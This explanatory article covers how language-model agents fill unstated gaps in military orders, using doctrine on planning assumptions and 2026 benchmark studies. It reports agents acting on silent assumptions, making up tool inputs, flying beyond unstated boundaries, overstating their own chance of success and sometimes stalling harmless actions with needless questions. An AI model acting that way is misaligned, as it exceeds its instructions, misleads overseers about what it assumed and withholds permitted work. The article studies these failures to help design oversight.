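# How AI agents fill gaps in military orders with unstated assumptions

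## What an order can leave out and how an agent fills the gap

A military order rarely contains everything that the people carrying it out need to know. They fill in the rest from training, earlier orders and what they know of the commander, and if they fill it in wrongly, the operation can fail even though everybody obeyed. The same problem arises when the order goes to an AI agent built on a language model.

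Military planners have begun to design such software. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe a proposed system in which a language model interprets the operational plan during mission analysis, before planners develop, war-game and choose between courses of action. They note that security restrictions make it hard to judge how mature existing systems are. Most of the available measurements of gap-filling come from civilian work on research questions, file handling and office software. These measurements show how agents fill gaps, but they can't show how often agents would do so in a headquarters.

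An order is underspecified when it omits or leaves open something the recipient needs to carry it out as its author intended.

### From an order to tool calls

An agent here means a language model that acts through tools over several steps rather than only answering in text. A tool is a function in another program. One tool might look up a grid reference, and another might put a drone on a flight schedule. The model calls a tool by writing the function's name and a value for each of its inputs. *ACCORD* (2026), a paper on how agents match their actions to the state of the system they work in, describes the agent's job as translating a person's request into a sequence of such calls.

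The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model works from (its context), runs the tools and controls whether the model can ask a person questions. In rough outline, the harness first puts the order in the context, along with standing instructions, any reference documents it has and a description of each tool. The model then writes a tool call, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the context. These two steps repeat until the model writes a closing message.

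The harness affects how often an agent raises a gap in its orders. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same five models on the same 48 tasks in each of four harnesses. When it blurred or removed details, 26.6% of the runs in one harness contained a request for information or permission, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

If a scheduling function requires an end time, the model has to enter one even when the order didn't give it. An ordinary tool call has no field for where the value came from, so an 08:00 that the model guessed looks the same in the log as one that the order specified.

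### What a full order contains

The standard operation order, in the U.S. Army and many other forces, has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The situation paragraph covers the enemy, the terrain and nearby friendly units. The mission paragraph states who, what, when, where and why. Southern University's *Tac OPORD Outline*, a handout for officer cadets, calls execution "the How". Execution opens with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, then lists each unit's tasks. Sustainment covers supplies and casualties. According to a U.S. Marine Corps training handout, command and signal covers how the unit will communicate, where its key people will be and who takes over if the leader becomes a casualty.

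Some of the most useful details in an order come before its first paragraph. An older Army manual (copy hosted by The Black Vault) has a header line for the time zone used throughout the order, with Zulu time (Coordinated Universal Time) for operations that cross several zones. It also has a place there for the task organization, or allocation of forces. The Australian Army's *CJTF OIG OPORD 01 OP IRON GUARDIAN* (2022), an exercise order, sets Zulu time for the entire document in the same way.

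The U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024) treats the five-paragraph format partly as a checklist, so that leaders cover all the relevant details. But the Army also wants orders to be short, so leaders leave out unnecessary information and can write "no change" where an earlier warning order already covered an item. They also issue mission orders, which concentrate on the purpose and give subordinates as much freedom as possible in how to achieve it. Some gaps are therefore deliberate, and a recipient who demanded an answer to every one would be misunderstanding the format.

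Brief orders work among people partly because of the conversation around them. Right after the order, subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief, repeating back the mission, the intent, and their own tasks and purpose. An agent has no such conversation unless somebody builds one into the harness.

### An invented order with four gaps

Here is an invented example. A planning agent can task unarmed reconnaissance drones. Its context holds a map, a few scheduling tools and yesterday's roster, which lists four drones. One of the four has since moved to another unit. An officer sends the agent one sentence:

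> Screen the northern crossing and keep the route open for the relief convoy.

The sentence gives a what, a rough where and part of a why, but no who or when. Its gaps are either ambiguous details, which allow more than one reasonable reading, or missing details, which the recipient needs but the order does not contain. Huang and colleagues build their test tasks on the same distinction. In one task, the full version is a request for a precise count of the lines in a file, the ambiguous version is a request for a suitable summary of the file, and the missing version identifies the file but not what to produce.

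| Gap in the crossing order | Kind | Premise the agent might adopt | Tool call in which the premise disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to warn of movement or to delay it | Ambiguous | Warning is enough | `set_task(type="observe", altitude="high")` |
| Timing: no start, end or time zone | Missing | The convoy crosses soon after dawn, and the clock is Zulu | `schedule(start="04:00Z", end="08:00Z")` |
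| Boundaries: how far beyond the river | Missing | Five kilometres around the crossing | `set_area(centre="north_crossing", radius_km=5)` |
| Forces: which drones | Missing from the order, out of date in the roster | Yesterday's four drones are still available | `assign(drones=[1, 2, 3, 4])` |

Purpose is the easiest gap to overlook, because "screen" looks like a complete instruction. To a soldier with American training, a screen is a security task whose main point is early warning, and the platoon manual covers security operations and delay under separate headings. But the order also says to keep a route open, which might mean holding other traffic back. Even an unarmed drone can do a little of that by flying low over the road with its lights on. An agent that reads "screen" as "observe" may well be right. If it is wrong, the officer will see the road filling up, but the agent will have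 done nothing to prevent it.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes five civilian cases of this sort, built on verbs with two operational meanings, such as "finalize". No model pointed out the double meaning to the user in any of the five. The paper uses the term "safety-by-luck" for results where a model just happened to choose the less risky reading. Five cases chosen for discussion don't give a rate, but they show that a good outcome is poor evidence that the agent noticed the ambiguity.

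An order that leaves out timing details can lead an agent to send drones too late. Suppose that local time at the river is three hours ahead of Zulu and the convoy crosses at 06:00 local. The agent's window opens at 04:00 Zulu, which is 07:00 local, so the first drone arrives an hour after the convoy has gone, even though the schedule is internally valid. To prevent this, the order needed both a time zone in the header and a stated crossing time.

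Part of the five-kilometre circle lies across the river, possibly in another unit's area or over a border. If the officer meant the drones to stay on the near side, flying there is a boundary violation, meaning an action on the wrong object or one wider than the officer intended. People often leave out limits like this. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected questions that three junior researchers had put to a research agent and then reworded after seeing its answer. In 176 cases the final wording added something, and in 45% of those the addition included scope, such as the period, place or population the question was about. Three researchers are a tiny sample, and officers get more training in writing orders than researchers get in writing queries. Still, people outside academia also leave boundaries unstated.

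The roster is a slightly different case because the agent has an answer, but an old one. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites work by Sheng and colleagues in which agents act on a claim from a file or log without checking current evidence. If the scheduling system accepts the fourth assignment, a drone that another unit is counting on flies to the river.

Whether a detail counts as missing depends on what else the agent has. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. Armies often change a full order with a short fragmentary order that states only what has changed. If the crossing sentence were a fragmentary order, its times and boundaries would be in the parent order. A harness that failed to load the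 parent order would leave the agent with an underspecified order, and the officer would have no reason to suspect it.

### What the agent can do with a gap

An agent can fill some gaps by checking available sources. For example, a query to the live drone system would reveal the reassignment. *ACCORD* describes agents that instead fall back on expectations from training on similar instructions, and make up input values when they could have probed the system. But no query will reveal what the officer meant by "screen" unless somebody wrote it down. The agent has four options for gaps it can't fill by checking.

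The agent can send the officer a clarifying question, which is a request for the missing detail or for permission, such as "Do you want warning of movement, or do you want other traffic held back?" It can state an assumption and proceed, for instance by reporting that it is treating the task as observation from 04:00 to 08:00 Zulu. It can make a silent assumption, which is a premise it acts on without telling the person who gave the order. Or it can stop and leave the drones on the ground until someone resolves the matter.

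A stated assumption is one that the agent declares, whether or not it waits for a reply. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, applies the label "false confidence" to an agent that assumes without seeking validation when the uncertainty called for a question, even if the agent stated its assumption. That seems harsh if the officer reads the message in time to correct the assumption, but about right if the drones are already over the far bank by the time the officer reads it. Whether the label is fair depends largely on how much harm a wrong guess would do and whether anyone can still undo it.

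Asking or stopping can also be a mistake. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 acted too readily in one case and delayed a harmless action in another by asking for clarification it didn't need, so neither boldness nor caution alone explains its errors.

Language models, like people, readily fill gaps without comment, because doing so is a large part of understanding language. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested models on building instructions that sometimes left out details. Every model filled them in from context, with no examples and no instruction to do so. When the speaker meant the words literally, the plausible guess was often wrong, and the models still leaned towards it, though less consistently. Both models and human participants gave lower certainty ratings to the underspecified instructions than to the complete ones. Asking for a rating could therefore reveal some sign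 of the gap, but an officer who receives only a finished flight schedule would miss it.

### Hallucinations and broken limits

A factual hallucination is a false claim about the world that a model presents as true. If the agent reported a fifth drone that no record lists, that would be one, and a check against the records would catch it. The five-kilometre radius is a different kind of error. No record holds the correct figure, because the officer never wrote it down, and so nothing contradicts the agent's choice. (Usage varies. *ACCORD* applies the word "hallucinating" to made-up input values as well.)

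Wen and colleagues have evidence that the two errors can occur separately. They took complete research questions, removed or obscured the scope, technical terms and preferences, and compared the answers. Answers to the altered questions met the original need substantially less well. But for the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly, rising 0.45 percentage points for one and falling 2.14 for the other. Likewise, a staff officer who fact-checked the crossing plan could find every statement in it true and approve it.

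An agent can disobey a limit only if it has received it. Had the officer written "do not fly beyond the river", the same circle on the map would have broken an order. Huang and colleagues scored their agents against the same limits whether or not the task mentioned them. Agents stayed within the limits in 98.7% of runs when the task mentioned them and in 4.7% when it did not. The second figure mostly does not count against the agents, because the test environments deliberately offered restricted tools and the scoring applied rules that nobody had given them. The figures suggest that agents keep to the limits they are given but do not supply missing ones. An investigator who asked only whether the agent had broken an order would clear it, and the next order with the same omission could produce the same flights.

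Compliance with vague limits falls in between, at 46.6%. One scheduling task prohibited clearly secret material but described the tools for reading profiles as resources for the job. An agent that opened a profile had either broken the rule or interpreted it loosely, and the log of its actions would look the same in both cases.

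## How military doctrine treats assumptions

Human staffs also work from incomplete orders. U.S. doctrine lets them base plans on assumptions, provided they write down the important ones, tell the commander about them and keep checking them.

Most of the rules on assumptions are in two manuals. Joint Publication (JP) 5-0, *Joint Planning*, covers operations that involve several services, and Field Manual (FM) 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, covers the Army. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on how divisions plan large-scale combat operations, lists both May 2022 and November 2024 editions of FM 5-0. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's web page *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes JP 5-0 as the keystone document for joint planning but gives no edition date. The joint definitions below come from the 2006 and 2017 editions of JP 5-0. According to a notice on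 the same web page, joint doctrine is official advice and the commander's judgment is paramount, so a commander may depart from any of these rules.

### Two tests for an assumption

The 2006 edition of JP 5-0 defines a fact as a statement of information known to be true, such as the verified position of a unit. It defines a planning assumption as a supposition about the current situation or the future that planners treat as true because they lack facts. Marshall (2011) quotes both definitions in *The Joker Is Wild*, an article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, to criticize what the manual did with them. He was a retired brigadier general and a former deputy director of plans at U.S. European Command.

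An assumption must be valid, meaning likely to be true, and necessary, meaning that planning cannot continue without it. *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, Hammons's primer for joint planners, quotes the 2017 edition's wording: "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue".

People misuse assumptions in at least two ways. One is to assume that part of the solution will happen by itself. Hammons gives the example of a planner who assumes that friendly forces will control the sea by the ninth day, when winning that control is probably a task for the navy. The other is to list everything that is probably true but unconfirmed. Staffs do this "very often", according to *MDMP & Risk* (Barton, 2025), an article on the Army's military decision-making process by an officer who helps train captains. Many items on such a list fail the second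 test. Barton would also leave out any assumption that presents neither a challenge nor an opportunity.

Read strictly, the necessity test rules out assuming anything the planner could look up, such as whether the drone roster in the northern crossing example was still right.

Human planners have a similar problem with outdated lists. Hammons explains that the Pentagon publishes its tables of available forces quarterly, while the most detailed plans take 18 to 24 months to write. Planners therefore have to state which table they are assuming. He also advises them to write assumptions in the future tense. This is useful, but the definition of an assumption also covers the present, and a premise about the present is easy to mistake for a fact.

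Both writers want a short list of assumptions, so many small ones are never written down. This probably does little harm among officers with the same training, who would mostly fill the gaps in the same way. Nobody has the same reason to expect that an agent would fill them as those officers would.

Assumptions also pass down the chain of command. Under the 2006 edition, subordinate commanders treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true unless they have proof otherwise, but they should challenge any that look unrealistic. They can only challenge an assumption if the higher headquarters has labelled it as one.

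### One assumption from planning to execution

Marshall uses the example of evacuating civilians from a country in crisis. The commander wants to get U.S. citizens and certain other nationals out safely and keep the embassy secure. Marshall finds several unstated premises: that evacuees can reach the collection points, that a safe haven will be available, and that there will be enough aircraft or ships. If military transport falls short, the plan may depend on contractors, so the staff might assume that chartered aircraft will be available.

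The staff records the assumption during mission analysis, the early stage when it works out what the order requires. In the joint process, determining facts and developing assumptions is the fourth activity of that stage. The aircraft assumption is necessary because the staff cannot schedule flights without knowing how many seats there are. Its validity depends on the threat. Marshall points out that contractors may not fly if the evacuation meets armed opposition.

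Next the staff briefs the commander, who can approve the assumption, reject it or tell the staff to find something more certain. A commander who approves it at least knows that the plan depends on a private company's willingness to fly.

The staff then turns the assumption into a question, such as whether the company will fly into this airport and at what level of threat. Barton says the staff can send a request for information to someone who may know the answer, or use the unit's own collection plan, which assigns scouts and sensors to gather information. The most important questions go on a short list called the commander's critical information requirements. The 2006 manual listed information needed to confirm or refute an assumption as one example of such a requirement. Marshall thinks this understates the connection, because the whole purpose of these requirements is to fill the information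 gaps that assumptions cover in the meantime.

Staffs keep monitoring assumptions as the operation approaches. In the divisions Harrell describes, a plans cell works on the fight after next and hands its plan to a future operations cell, which prepares for the next fight. The future operations cell also uses incoming reports and reconnaissance to turn assumptions "into facts or non-facts."

If the company signs a contract and the airport stays quiet, the assumption becomes a fact. If the company pulls out, the staff has to replace the assumption, and it should already have a branch plan, or prepared alternative, which here might be ships from the nearest port. Hammons suggests deriving the list of branch plans from the assumptions by asking what would follow if each one failed. Barton does something similar in the wargame, where the staff plays out a plan turn by turn against an imagined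 enemy. After each turn, the staff rereads its assumptions and checks whether any has become relevant. Some lead to a decision point, where the commander may have to depart from the main plan, while others only show that the plan needs more detail.

### The confirmation brief and the backbrief

All of this applies only to assumptions that the staff has noticed. Two spoken checks give the commander a chance to catch some that the staff has missed.

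Subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief right after receiving the order, repeating back their understanding of it, including how their mission relates to those of other units. They give a backbrief later, once they have had time to plan, to explain how they intend to accomplish the mission. Harrell recommends an orders briefing for each phase of a campaign, followed by a backbrief and rehearsals.

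A confirmation brief can expose a misreading of the order. Barton, for example, rejects "minimize collateral damage" as a description of the end state because no one can agree on what it means, such as whether it forbids soldiers to return fire in a town or destroy a bridge to stop a counterattack. A commander can correct a subordinate who says "so we leave the bridges standing," but won't detect the same misunderstanding if the subordinate repeats the phrase word for word. The brief also comes too early to reveal premises that the subordinate will adopt while planning.

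The backbrief is better suited to catching unstated assumptions. By then, an assumption about timing or forces has become a departure time or a number of aircraft. If the commander hears that the first evacuation flight leaves the main airport at noon, and knows that the airport closes at ten, he or she will notice the mistake.

A backbrief exposes a wrong assumption only if the commander knows something that the subordinate doesn't. If both take it for granted that the charter company will fly, neither has a reason to mention it. A backbrief is also a summary, so the commander may hear "four aircraft" without learning that the number came from an old list.

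Harrell prefers a face-to-face handover between planning cells, partly because the receiving team asks questions and spots problems that the original planners no longer see. He thinks this can take fifteen minutes. He criticizes units that have one officer carry a plan through all the cells, because then nobody new examines it.

### Marshall's criticism

Marshall had two main complaints about the 2006 edition. First, it told staffs to try to resolve all assumptions before issuing the operation order, though it allowed exceptions. He worried that readers would conclude that work on assumptions ended once the order was issued, although commanders make decisions with incomplete information throughout an operation. Second, the manual required assumptions to be valid, but neither it nor any other doctrinal publication offered a method for deciding whether an assumption was valid or how much it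 mattered.

He proposed rating each assumption on six measures, with a colour for each rating. The ends of his scales are:

| Measure | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is true | Improbable | Likely |
| Sensitivity | A small change produces a large shift | Negligible |
| Criticality | The plan fails | Negligible |
| Operational risk | The mission fails | Minor |
| Time window | Immediate | More than 48 hours |
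| Knowledge gap | Less than half answered | None |

Orange and amber fall in between, and black means uncertain. Marshall wants planners to revisit any assumption that looks extremely likely or extremely unlikely, because it may not be valid as stated. Any valid assumption that is at least somewhat sensitive to changing conditions should have a branch plan. The staff enters each assumption's ratings in a matrix, next to the related decision, information requirements and branch plan. In his sample matrix, one row records that the staff has confirmed an assumption, and another that a fragmentary order has already switched the force to a branch plan.

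The coloured matrix would make it harder to forget an assumption in the middle of an operation. But Marshall reports no trial of it, and the ratings are themselves the staff's guesses. He cites historical cases such as Germany's Schlieffen Plan in the First World War, which assumed that Britain would stay out and that France would fall in six weeks. These cases show the harm a bad assumption can do, but not whether the matrix would have changed anyone's mind.

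His remarks on implicit assumptions, which planners have not stated and may not have recognized, matter more for AI agents. Planners leave some of these assumptions unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. For instance, if the intelligence staff reports that the missile threat is negligible, that analysis may contain an unstated assumption, and the operations staff might need a branch plan with more missile defence.

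Marshall suggests looking for such premises in the commander's intent, the key tasks, the operating environment and each decision anticipated in the plan. He also suggests using a red team, a group trained to challenge plans. Hammons offers a simpler aid, a list of eight headings for planners to think through, including enemy behaviour, allied treaties and available forces. The list can help planners notice a premise they would otherwise miss, if it falls under one of the eight headings.

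### What trainers see

The U.S. Army's Mission Command Training Program runs large simulated campaigns for corps and division headquarters. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) draws on four of these exercises. It lists under-developed branch plans and too little use of the commander's critical information requirements among the weaknesses in decision-making. These are the two parts of the process that staffs use to deal with an assumption after writing it down.

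Harrell, drawing on the same program, reports that in most exercises divisions skip course-of-action analysis, the step that contains the wargame. He wants the future operations cell to revisit the planners' assumptions during this step. He adds that cells usually hand work over to each other by dropping digital files in a folder. The future operations cell has only five authorized posts and relies on other sections to send people to its meetings, an arrangement he says doesn't work.

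Many assumptions, then, probably go unreviewed even in well-staffed headquarters. But neither publication counts how often a staff failed to record an assumption or return to it, so they provide no human failure rate to compare with an agent's. Showing that agents are worse than staffs at this would require other evidence.

### A requirement for weapons

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, contains a related rule. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, testing must help ensure that a weapon system completes engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version of this passage mentioned the time frame but not the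 area.

In effect, designers have to build in the choice between stopping and asking. The rule would not cover the drones at the northern crossing, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it presumably would not cover planning software that only drafts a schedule.

Even for a weapon, this kind of check must compare the engagement with a time limit and an area. If the operator never set an area and the software supplied one, the weapon could complete its engagement in the wrong area without stopping or requesting operator input.

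### Knowing that one is assuming

The staff process has the same weak point, because somebody has to notice that a premise is an assumption before the staff can test it, put it to the commander or prepare a branch plan. Marshall admits that even experienced planners may completely miss their own implicit assumptions. Colleagues can sometimes catch these assumptions. For example, a logistics officer may question a figure that an infantry officer never thought about.

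An agent that works alone has no such colleagues. If it enters an end time in a scheduling tool and doesn't recognize that the time is its own assumption, it will leave the time off any list of assumptions it writes and present it in a backbrief as part of the order.

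## When it is reasonable to act on an assumption

Suppose the agent has noticed that the northern crossing order sets no boundary for the drones. It could ask the officer, or assume a five-kilometre circle and carry on. In decision theory, the choice depends on how much better the agent would do, on average, with the answer than without it. This difference is called the value of information, and a question is worth asking when that value outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

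### Asking or guessing

A simple version needs three numbers. Let p be the chance that the assumption is right, W the cost if it is wrong, and A the cost of asking, including the officer's time and any delay. An agent that acts silently loses W with probability 1 − p, so its average loss is (1 − p)W. An agent that asks pays A whatever the answer is. If the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

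(1 − p)W > A.

For the boundary gap, suppose the agent is 90% sure of its assumption (p = 0.9), a mistake would do 100 units of harm (W = 100), and asking would do 5 (A = 5). The units are invented. Acting without asking would do 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of harm on average, so the agent should ask. It would have to be more than 95% sure before acting without asking did less harm on average. But if a mistake would do only 20 units of harm, the average would fall to 2, and 90% confidence would justify a guess.

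This is why a fixed confidence cutoff works badly. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model assign probabilities to what the user might want, simulate the answers to several possible questions, and ask the best one only if the expected gain outweighed the burden of asking. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers set the stakes themselves, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, but a headquarters has no agreed values for mistakes such as sending a drone to the wrong side of a river.

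*LHAW* ranks missing details by criticality × (1 − guessability). This is the same as (1 − p)W, with guessability as p and criticality as W, so it covers half of the rule. The paper leaves the other half, the burden of asking, for separate study.

People follow the rule only roughly, because being unsure affects whether they ask more than the stakes do. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), about 120 participants read short scenarios in which someone told them to do something, such as fetch a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They then rated how likely they were to ask which one was meant. Going from one option to two raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, and adding a third made no further difference. The risk of a more serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about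 4 points.

### Listing the assumption

The agent can also write down its assumption for the officer to read before the drones take off. Suppose reading it counts as a loss of 1, and the officer catches a share d of wrong assumptions in time to correct them with no further loss. The average loss is then 1 + (1 − p)(1 − d)W.

| What the agent does about the boundary | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
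| Acts silently | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Asks | 5 | 5 |
| Lists it, and the reader catches 70% of errors | 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 | 4 |
| Lists it, and the reader catches 30% of errors | 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 | 8 |

With these numbers, listing assumptions is better than leaving them unstated if the reader catches more than 10% of the errors, but it is better than asking a question only if the reader catches more than 60%. Whether real reviewers catch that many needs to be measured.

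### Four assumptions at once

If the agent fills each of the crossing order's four gaps with an assumption that is 90% likely to be right, and the assumptions are independent, all four will be right about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and at least one will be wrong about a third of the time.

An agent that judges the gaps one at a time can miss this. Suppose any single error ruins the mission, a loss of 100, and each question now adds a loss of 8. If the agent asks about none of the four gaps, the expected loss is about 34. Settling just one gap raises the chance of success from 66% to 73%, which reduces the expected loss by only about 7, so an agent that looked only one question ahead would ask nothing. Yet asking about all four brings the total loss to 32, which is less than staying silent. The agent should consider the questions as a set, and preferably send them in one message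 so that it interrupts the officer only once.

The four assumptions may not be independent, though. If they all depend on a parent order that the harness failed to load, they may well be right or wrong together. The chance that all four are right could then be as high as 90%, and one question about the parent order might settle all of them.

### Checking before asking

An agent can check some assumptions without asking a person. Suppose a database query has a penalty of 0.5 and an 80% chance of settling a question, while asking the officer has a penalty of 5. Querying first, and asking only if the query fails, has an average penalty of 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5. In general, the agent should check first when the chance of success times A, the penalty for asking, exceeds the penalty for checking. A query to the live drone system easily meets this condition, and its answer may be more current than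 the officer's memory. It also leaves the officer free for questions that no database can answer.

The agent should also know when to stop searching. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search records, ask a shared human or get on with other work. Every failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success, but after four failures the fifth has only about a 4% chance. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that has already asked and is waiting should stop searching after five failures.

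Slow checks are an exception. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking straight away, because the person can answer while the agent works. The agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. This hardly matters for a query that takes a second, but if the check is a half-hour reconnaissance flight, the agent should probably send the question before the drone takes off. A sensor check can also be the action in doubt, since flying over the far bank to see who is there might itself be a boundary violation.

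### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The formula uses the true p, but the agent has only its own estimate. Suppose it believes it is 97% likely to be right about the boundary when the real figure is 70%. It calculates an expected loss of 3 from assuming, which is less than the loss of 5 from asking, so it doesn't ask, even though the true expected loss from assuming is 30.

Errors of this size are plausible. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate how likely agents built on the same model were to succeed at each of 100 software tasks. After reviewing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but the actual rate was 22%. The other two models were also overconfident. The estimates cover whole coding tasks, so they don't show how wrong an agent would be about a single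 gap in an order.

Correcting an agent's average confidence is fairly easy. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical adjustment brought stated confidence close to the observed success rate. But the model's confidence estimates distinguished poorly between successes and failures, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. After the adjustment, it would give nearly every task the same modest estimate, which doesn't help an agent decide which gap to ask about. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes training a confidence signal at each step on whether the whole task succeeded. This training needs many attempts with known results, and military operations supply few.

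A second agent may not help much either. Before execution, the three models in the software study agreed on the predicted outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told reviewing agents to look for faults in the finished work, agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. An agent and a reviewing model with similar tendencies may make the same wrong assumption, as a commander and a subordinate can in a backbrief.

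### When nobody can undo the damage

W is also a guess, and in experiments agents have been largely insensitive to the size of the possible damage. W can be small if someone can correct the mistake afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, the assistant often calculated that it would gain nothing by asking. A drone circling too far upstream on the near bank is similarly easy to correct, because the officer can move it.

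A drone flown over a border may start an exchange of fire that no correction can reverse. If W is 10,000, the agent should ask even at 99.9% confidence. If W has no upper limit, (1 − p)W exceeds A for every p below 1, so the agent can no longer use the formula to decide which doubts are worth asking about.

The 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* lists some more cautious rules that might suit agents with incomplete instructions. One is to plan for the worst case. Another, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes. If an order's silence about a boundary creates a 10% chance of losing 100, the worst 5% of outcomes are all losses of 100, so this rule scores the risk as 100 rather than the average loss of 10. These rules protect against rare disasters, but an agent that applied them to every gap in its orders would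 rarely act.

The agent can often take a more limited action instead. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a calendar assistant that decided whether to do nothing, ask or act based on how likely the user was to want an appointment. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week rather than guess. Similarly, the agent at the river could patrol the near bank, which the order almost certainly allows, while the question about the far bank is still open.

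### When the officer doesn't know

The calculation so far assumes that the officer's answer is correct. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember users' preferences, models the expected loss from asking as a fixed amount plus a term for the chance of a wrong answer. If the officer gives a wrong boundary with probability e, this loss is A + eW. With the original numbers, an error rate of 5% brings it to 10, the same as for not asking. The paper doesn't measure how accurate people's answers are. An officer is the best source on what he or she intended, but may not know where the next unit's area begins, so that question should go to whoever keeps the map.

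A question is also wasted if its answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its possible actions (*Proactive Service Agents*, 2026). Authorization is important for a military agent. It may be 99% sure that the officer would approve a flight over the far bank and still need to ask, because predicting the answer correctly doesn't give it permission.

### Tempo and lost communications

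Stopping to ask about an order may do more harm in combat than in a quiet planning room. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on mission command, gives reasons for going ahead. Combat requires more decisions than one person can keep up with, and subordinates often understand the situation in front of them better than their commander does. Waiting for perfect intelligence can also increase the risk or cause a unit to miss an opportunity. The Army therefore requires subordinates to use their initiative when orders no longer fit the situation, and a subordinate who is unsure whether to make contact or seize a fleeting opportunity should act if the action is within the commander's intent.

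Delay increases A, the expected loss from asking. Suppose the agent finds the boundary gap half an hour before the convoy crosses, and there is a 20% chance that the officer will answer too late. If an unscreened convoy also counts as a loss of 100, waiting adds 20 to A, bringing it to 25, compared with 10 for a silent guess.

A commander with many agents can also receive too many questions at once. If ten agents each ask four, the commander has 40 to answer, and every answer delays the rest. Some of these questions will be needless. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that models often intervened when they already had a justified action available. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each task on its own cannot always identify which question the person should answer next. In their example, the person should answer the more urgent of two questions first. If a third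 task arrives that only the person can resolve, the less urgent question should go first, because a search will probably settle the urgent one. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating agents cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simpler rules. The simulations assume that answers are always correct and that the agents know the relevant probabilities.

When the link to headquarters is down, the agent can't get an answer. In an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis, an Army leader named Townsend says soldiers must be able to execute orders "without continuous communication or leader interaction." If an agent stopped whenever it lost contact, the convoy would get no warning, and an enemy could ground the drones just by jamming the radio.

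The manual illustrates initiative with the American paratroopers who landed in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found instead of spending hours regrouping, and some German reports gave ten times their real number. Armies tend to choose successful examples for their manuals, but waiting for new orders would have given up much of the surprise.

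### What the agent lacks

Those paratroopers had trained together and knew what the landing was for. The U.S. Army bases this freedom to act on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, and expects commanders to give more of it to subordinates who have shown good judgment. A newly installed agent hasn't yet shown the officer its judgment. If it still doesn't know the purpose of the mission, it also can't be sure it is acting within the commander's intent.

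Even the Army's case for initiative leaves room for subordinates to ask questions. If time permits, they try to tell the commander about the new situation and what they recommend, so that the commander can consider the effects on other units. For example, an air-defence crew on the far bank might shoot at a drone that nobody had told them about. The manual also gives river crossings as an example of operations that may need tighter control, because many units have to coordinate their actions.

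For subordinates who have room to act, the manual recommends that they "report what they intend to do and then execute" unless the commander refuses permission. The agent could report that it will patrol the near bank from 02:00 Zulu and extend the circle across the river at 02:30 unless the officer objects. This works only if the officer sees the message in time, and if the radio is jammed, the agent could mistake silence for consent. The officer can address this by adding "If you lose contact, stay on the near bank" to the original order.

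## Experiments that remove details from an agent's task

Researchers can measure how an agent handles a gap by giving it the same task twice, once in full and once with a detail removed. If the tools, files and scoring stay the same, the missing detail is the most likely cause of any difference in the results. Three groups did this in 2026 with office and software work. None tested a military order, but the details they removed resemble three of the four gaps in the northern crossing order: purpose, boundaries and forces.

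### Finishing the task and keeping to its limits

AM-Bench, the set of 48 tasks that Huang and colleagues ran in four harnesses, has seven versions of each task. One version is complete, and each of the other six leaves out one part of the task or makes it ambiguous. That part may be the goal (the result the agent should produce), the context (the files, people and systems involved) or the constraints (what the agent may open or change, and what needs approval). The tasks include setting permissions on a shared folder, scheduling meetings across time zones and building a sales report. Each of the five models attempted every version three times in every harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run could last up to five minutes, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

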